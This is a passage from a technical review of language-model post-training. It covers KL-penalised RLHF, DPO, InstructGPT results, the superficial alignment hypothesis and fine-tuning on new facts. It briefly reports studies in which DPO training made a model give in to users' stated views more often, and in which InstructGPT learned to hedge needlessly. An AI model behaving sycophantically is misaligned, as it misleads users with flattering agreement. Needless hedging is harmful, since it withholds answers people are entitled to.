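J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts and π's responses to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

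Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best solution gives all the probability to the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward matches human preferences perfectly. With it, the best solution is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies when the reward comes from checking answers instead of from human preferences.

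Suppose a question has one correct answer, with a reference probability of 0.2, and one wrong answer, with 0.8. If the correct answer scores 2β higher, its weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, and its new probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or about 0.65. If the wrong answer scores 2β higher instead, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 5.91), or about 0.03.

In the first case, a test that takes the model's most probable answer would record a new success, although the model could already produce the correct answer. In the second case, the same test would record no change, because the model's most probable answer was wrong both before and after. Repeated sampling would reveal the loss, since the chance of getting the correct answer at least once in eight tries falls from 83% to 23%.

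### Answers that start with almost no probability

The formula multiplies the reference probability, so a very small probability usually stays small. If the correct answer starts at one in a million, an advantage of 2β raises it to only about seven in a million. Raising it to 50% would take an advantage of about 13.8β over all other answers, and a probability of exactly zero could never rise. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes this as a drawback of the penalty, which preserves variety but can hold back valid answers that have low probability under the base model.

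A weaker penalty doesn't always help. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. An acceptable but rare answer that scores the same as a common one therefore stays just as rare relative to it.

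How large an obstacle the formula presents depends on β. InstructGPT used 0.02, so 13.8β is only 0.28 points of reward, which corresponds to a labeller preferring the answer 57% of the time. In theory, that mild preference would be enough for the optimal policy to raise a one-in-a-million answer to even odds. But a run that samples about eight responses per prompt would almost never produce such an answer, so it could not reward it. For very rare answers, the main obstacle in practice was probably sampling rather than the penalty.

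Real training can miss the optimum for several other reasons. Computing the optimum exactly would require scoring every possible response (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so PPO works towards it using samples. PPO also limits the size of each update to keep training stable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reward rises slowly when the reward model, however accurate, gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained currently produces. A run of fixed length may then end well short of the optimum.

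Some correct answers may become less likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which studies training with correctness rewards, finds that improbable correct answers get few, small updates, while reinforcing the dominant correct answer takes probability away from them. The opposite could also happen. Because all prompts share the same weights, learning to answer some questions directly could raise the probability of a correct answer to another question, even if that answer was never sampled in training.

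### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the optimum so that it gives the reward in terms of the two models: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

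L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Training with this loss requires only a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampling from the model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with up to 6 billion parameters.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred response drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.03. The loss falls, but other responses now have 87% of the probability instead of 50%, and nobody has compared them with anything. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability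 are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, but the loss doesn't ensure that. In experiments reported in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), the effect also persisted: 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three.

### Generalisation to new users, labellers and instructions

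Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly on prompts from customers whose data they had excluded from training. Labellers preferred its responses to those of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with solved examples, so the better prompt closed only part of the gap. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and the team used the prefix that the reward model scored highest. Labellers also preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

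A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The team also divided its training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups used in training. However, the separate labellers were hired through the same two companies as the training labellers, so the result doesn't show that the wider public would agree.

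The evidence on new kinds of instruction is more anecdotal. About 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT wrote a French story about a frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do, and explained the purpose of a list in a code example, though not quite correctly. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure such abilities systematically. They also report that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the training seems more likely to have made existing abilities easier to use than to have taught the model French or programming.

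The comparison with instruction tuning on public datasets is more systematic. The team fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from the FLAN data, and another on roughly a million from the T0 data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this advantage. The FLAN and T0 versions also lost to the model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations alone, winning 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. One reason is that about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, the kinds of task that public datasets concentrate on. InstructGPT's win rate against the demonstration model, 73.4%, is a better measure of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added. Every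 model was tested on the kind of prompts InstructGPT had trained on, so the results show generalisation to new customers more than to new types of task.

### Truthfulness and invented content

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Human evaluators found that InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Specially trained models also graded the answers given under three prompts: six example questions with answers, an instruction to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and the two combined. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative for the 175-billion-parameter models.

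| Prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved questions | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

When the prompt included solved questions, nearly all of the gain came after the demonstration stage. After that stage, the RLHF model without pretraining text saw only scores for its own responses and no reference answers, so it is unlikely to have learned new facts, such as what coughing does to the heart. The rewards probably made it less likely to repeat myths from its pretraining text and more likely to give answers it could already produce, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

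The gain also depends heavily on the prompt. With the same weights, InstructGPT scores from 31.5% to 68.9%. Under the combined prompt, 94.4% of the answers from the RLHF model without pretraining text were true, but only 58.8% were both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Such hedging matters for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as well as for truthfulness scores.

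On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, labellers found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues call these tasks "closed-domain", a term easily confused with "closed-book" question answering, in which the model has to recall the facts because the prompt does not supply them. The lower rate shows that InstructGPT was more faithful to a source, but it does not measure how many facts the model could recall without one.

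### The alignment tax

RLHF also made some scores worse. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of performance on some tasks caused by training a model to behave as people want. They reported it on four tests:

- SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer
- DROP, which asks questions that require reasoning over a passage, such as comparing numbers
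- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description
- translation from French to English

The table gives results for models with 175 billion parameters, prompted with solved examples. F1 measures the overlap in words between a response and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
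|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The remedy was to keep some of the original training going. Alongside each update from the reward, the team made an update that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, which adds a term to the objective:

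J_mix(π) = J(π) + γ × E[log π(pretraining text)]

InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining examples for every sampled response and set γ, the weight on the pretraining gradients, to 27.8. This doubled the training time but barely affected labellers' preferences. SQuAD scores recovered fully, HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, and DROP and translation scores regained most of what they had lost during RLHF. The method worked less well when prompts contained no solved examples. On DROP in that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, and adding pretraining text did little to reverse it.

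Increasing the drift penalty instead of adding pretraining text did not restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's performance on SQuAD and DROP, even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. It also greatly reduced the reward. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers many other kinds of writing, including kinds similar to these tests.

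Part of the drop in test scores after RLHF may come from how the model words its answers. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest group was aged 25 to 44" is correct but gets an F1 of only 50 under simple word overlap. Wording can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell by about three points on HellaSwag, where fixed options are ranked by probability. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the loss on the other tests was due to longer or differently worded answers.

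The original alignment tax is weak evidence about stored knowledge because none of the four tests requires recalling facts from memory. SQuAD and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer. Finding out whether post-training makes particular facts harder to retrieve requires comparing answers item by item.

### What supplies the preferences now

Recent recipes still use human comparisons, but often indirectly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a large Qwen model as a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score. The training data included human preferences from two existing collections and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a similar reward model to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. In InstructGPT, by contrast, labellers ranked responses from the models being trained. One researcher's notes on DeepSeek-V4,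 *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), also describe a generative reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

Whether reward models give better scores when they write out an assessment seems to depend on their size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a number did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters than generative models, which write out an assessment. But the number-only models improved little even at 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

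Another approach scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and uses them as the reward for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. On held-out health questions graded with expert-written rubrics, the model did better at every checkpoint tested than one trained with a rival method's rubrics. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics or correctness rewards as a standard stage of post-training. Its runs use no drift penalty, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply to them. RLHF remains in use alongside these methods. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using both correctness rewards and RLHF for the larger model, then training specialist models, including one for alignment, and combining their abilities in the final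 model.

Developers can also create preference pairs without asking anyone to compare responses. For 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, the developers assumed that a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that fine-tuning the reasoning model directly on the preferred responses lowered its scores on every test, while DPO on the same pairs raised them, so the contrast between the two responses evidently matters.

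Pairs made this way can also have unintended effects on behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in to a user's stated view. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later training with correctness rewards. The pairs based on model size raised it more than the GPT-judged pairs. A model with this habit may get a fact right when asked plainly but wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer.

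## Whether post-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training had unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalised this idea in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write good answers along with many other kinds of text, and post-training gets it to write the good answers. They reasoned that a fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough to tune a base model.

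### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the responses were written in the style of a helpful assistant.

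Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and DaVinci003's 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and rated half of them excellent. Only six failed to do what the prompt asked.

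Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis more directly. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

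The hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities, but the main evidence for it is still preferences between responses. Nobody scored LIMA on a test of facts or mathematics, and people comparing two well-written responses can easily overlook an error in one of them.

### Assistants without ordinary instruction tuning

A prompt can produce much of the effect of post-training without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three example exchanges. They put it in front of each question to a base model and had OpenAI models score the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality and safety. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Llama-2-chat, the version that Meta tuned with RLHF. Mistral-7B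 with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version (4.63 against 4.44), but the weaker Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored slightly lower than its tuned version (4.33 against 4.47).

Lin and colleagues also examined where tuned and base models diverge. They had a tuned model write an answer and, at every token, checked how the base model ranked that token given the question and the answer so far. Across 1,000 examples, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The tokens on which the two models differed most were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. Most words that carried the facts were already the base model's first choice.

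This agreement does not show that the base model could have reached the answers on its own, because at each step it was continuing the tuned model's words. A single changed token can also decide whether an answer is right. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. Lin and colleagues themselves think that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require tuning.

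Hewitt and colleagues then tried kinds of training that seem unsuited to producing an assistant. In the simplest, they fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. In others, they trained on a single narrow task. A language model compared each resulting model's responses with those of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA. The win rates were corrected for length, and 50% would mean equal quality.

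| Training data | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) | OLMo-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A further test suggests why training on responses alone works so well. It compared the probabilities a model gave to two responses after an instruction, one written for that instruction and one for a different instruction. Base Llama-2-7B gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model had therefore already learned which responses go with which instructions, but it gave other kinds of continuation more probability than either response. Training on responses makes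 assistant-like text more probable in general, and the model's existing association between instructions and responses then favours the matching one. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result from the same kind of training.

Hewitt and colleagues reproduced some of the effect of instruction tuning without further training, by adjusting Llama-2-7B's output with three hand-written rules. The rules steadily raised the probability of ending the response, changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts and penalised repetition. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, although the rules contain no facts or task descriptions.

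These models were still clearly worse than properly tuned ones, and Wei and colleagues also found in ablations of FLAN that training with instructions helped. Another possible objection is that the base models had already been trained on instruction data during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included such data, and the results for OLMo were similar.

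Other researchers have limited how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, which brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, too little space to hold the arithmetic that the problems require. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, so the size of the update needed depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knew.

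### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat-style comparisons are the wrong test. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and multi-step questions, and scored them on standard benchmarks. In every case the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

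P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b differs between models and tasks. If it were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its score. The curve never levels off, but accuracy can't go above 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range. The largest training sets had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples, depending on the task.

They also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on GSM8K problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to those questions, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because it shows that a judge can favour a model for its assistant-like style even when most of its answers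 are wrong. On multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

An analysis of the wrong answers found that format errors fell sharply after 100 examples and then stayed about level, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", and add that fine-tuning can also teach a model facts from after its pretraining.

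Part of the disagreement comes from how they restate the hypothesis. They say a few examples should "saturate" performance, meaning that further examples would add nothing, while Zhou and colleagues had written only that a few could "sufficiently tune" a model. The rising scores also fit either explanation of what training does, since accuracy would improve whether several thousand worked solutions taught a model to reason in new ways or made it use methods from pretraining more reliably.

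Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the OLMo models, thinks post-training brings out existing abilities but still rejects the hypothesis. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team works on aerodynamics all season, and the best teams gain more from this than from a new chassis. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, mostly through better post-training.

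Lambert objects to the word "superficial", arguing that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model but has effects well beyond style. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on many other reasoning tests. A few thousand examples may be enough for chat benchmarks, but Meta would not have trained its chat models on LIMA's data alone.

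Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and says the main difficulty is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Lambert suggests assuming by default that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This assumption is reasonable for deciding how to train a model, but it is hard to test as a scientific claim because almost any skill has some precedent in trillions of words of text.

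### Changes at the output and changes inside the model

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its output layer. They trained the output layer of base Llama 2 to imitate the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat and kept the rest of the model frozen.

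The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, and on TruthfulQA the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B (%) | TruthfulQA, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base with the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
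| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new output layer reproduced 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It reproduced all of the improvement on two tests for toxic and harmful responses, whereas fine-tuning on LIMA's data made the scores on both slightly worse.

In one problem from the study, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignored the quantities and added 68, 80 and 55. With the new output layer, it set out the steps and found the correct costs of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their total as $894. Llama-2-chat followed the same steps and reached the right total, $694. The change in style improved the reasoning by getting the model to work through the problem, but it did not fix the addition. The two totals differ by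 only one digit, so a count of changed tokens would barely reflect the error.

Experiments by Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, suggest that post-training can change how a model uses information deep inside the network, not only at the output layer, while leaving the information itself largely intact. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states, on six base models and their post-trained versions. In one test, the probes classified statements as true or false, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Japan". They did so almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked, a problem that post-training corrected.

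Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained models were on average worse at telling than the base models, even though probes still separated human from AI texts well. Where checkpoints from each stage were available, the change arose during supervised fine-tuning and involved early layers of the network. This change would not be superficial under Chen and colleagues' definition, since a new output layer could not reproduce it, but it might be under Zhou and colleagues' definition, since the model seems to have had the information all along.

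### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how much information is needed to describe a change to a model, rather than where in the model the change occurs. They define a task as a set of inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs.

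The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ. Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights, θ, for free, it may be much shorter:

C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : P scores at least δ on T when given θ}

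The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model can do many tasks that are complex without one.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones in three ways, each based on an existing argument for the hypothesis.

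| Approach | What the program stores | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A compressed prompt with a few solved examples | Puts the prompt before each question |
| Training data | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Added weights | A small set of extra parameters | Attaches them to the model, then answers |

The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes few bits to store. The length also includes the Python script, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

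Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and the instruction-following test IFEval. With minimal prompts, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Ordinary code takes up at least 2,080 bits of every program, which is about half or more of the shortest ones here. Programs that used prompts generally did best at the shortest lengths, those that used training data at middle lengths, and those that added weights at the longest.

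Base models often needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. The smaller Olmo 3 needed about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval, and SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes for GSM8K. After post-training, extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

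The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably not very informative about SmolLM3. It is about the size of three billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the best program appears to have stored a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers estimate that the GSM8K training data takes up only about 4 megabytes. A program could store that data and repeat the fine-tuning, which should give much the same model at less than a thousandth of the length.

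Both models' post-training included data for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain why such short programs were enough. They added tests of translation and natural language inference to help separate the effect of this data from a general effect. The comparison before and after post-training also seems to include more than post-training, because they define pretraining as the first stage only, and SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training.

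Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program the researchers tried got the base model close to 82.8%, even with fine-tuning on the full dataset. Either post-training added something, or there is a better program for the base model that they didn't find.

### What remains in dispute

That uncertainty affects every result of this kind, because the length of any program found is only an upper bound on the task's complexity. A short program proves that little information is needed, but finding only a long one doesn't rule out a shorter one. The evidence can therefore confirm the hypothesis for a task but can hardly refute it, and tests of stored knowledge have the same limitation. I(T_δ; θ) can't yet be calculated either, since that would require finding the shortest program that works without a pretrained model.

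Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose. Leaving these thresholds open resolves part of their disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, since a model may need very little information to reach 70% on a task and a great deal to reach 95%. But it also means two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about the hypothesis.

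The choice of threshold matters even more for factual knowledge. The ten solved questions that nearly tripled LaMDA-PT's score on TriviaQA amount to a program too short to hold many new facts. But if a question and its answer take about 100 bits to store, a 151-kilobyte program could hold some 12,000 new facts. A length that seems trivial for a skill such as arithmetic could therefore hold a lot of new knowledge, and none of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' main tests measures recall of facts.

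"Little training" is also ambiguous. Program length doesn't include the work of finding the program, so 13 parameters count as 26 bytes however long it took to find them. It is also measured one task at a time, whereas developers want one model that can do many tasks. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 50,000 times as many as LIMA's 750,000, but less than 0.5% of the number used in the first stage of SmolLM3's pretraining.

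Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring what a model learns during training instead. They record the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's average loss on unseen test examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss]

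Suppose the losses on four examples are 6, 1, 1 and 1 bits and the final test loss is 1 bit. The total loss above the final test loss is 5 bits, all from the first example. Donoway and colleagues argue that this pattern is typical of elicitation, because one example can show a model which of its existing abilities to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted. When a task has many separate parts to learn, the gain per example should instead rise until the model has seen most of them. *Bits That Count* reports such a difference in real models, and finds that when a model already had the ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to reach much of its best performance.

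This measure is ambiguous because learning a new answer format also produces a large early gain. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. The result also depends on the training algorithm, including the learning rate, so the same model and data can give different values.

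## Teaching new facts by supervised fine-tuning

Many fine-tuning examples state facts, and some of those facts are new to the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the answer "Warsaw". If the model already links Curie with Warsaw, training can lower the loss by making the model more likely to use that link when asked. If the question is instead about a village schoolteacher who never appeared in the pretraining data, there is no link to use, so training must either create one or make plausible town names more probable after any question of this kind. The second change would teach the model to answer such questions whether or not it has learned the answer.

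Several researchers, including John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, had suggested that teaching models new facts by supervised fine-tuning makes them hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Testing this requires estimating which facts a model had learned before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, made such an estimate for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They generated short questions from the open database Wikidata, covering 12 relations such as a person's birthplace or a musician's record label. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same relation. For every prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

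| Level | Rule | Example | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 19,528 |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 20,674 |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 13,825 |
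| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 27,673 |

One correct sample is enough for a fact to count as weakly known, so that group probably includes some lucky guesses, especially on questions with a few common answers, such as a person's occupation. The unknown group seems more reliable, because the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other questions.

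### False answers increase as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. The training and test questions had no people, places or other entities in common, so the model could not learn the test answers from training. A fall in test accuracy therefore mostly reflects questions that the model could have answered before fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards.

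The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it reproduced most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it reproduced all of them, and its test accuracy had usually fallen. A simple equation fitted to all the runs describes the relationship:

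Test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

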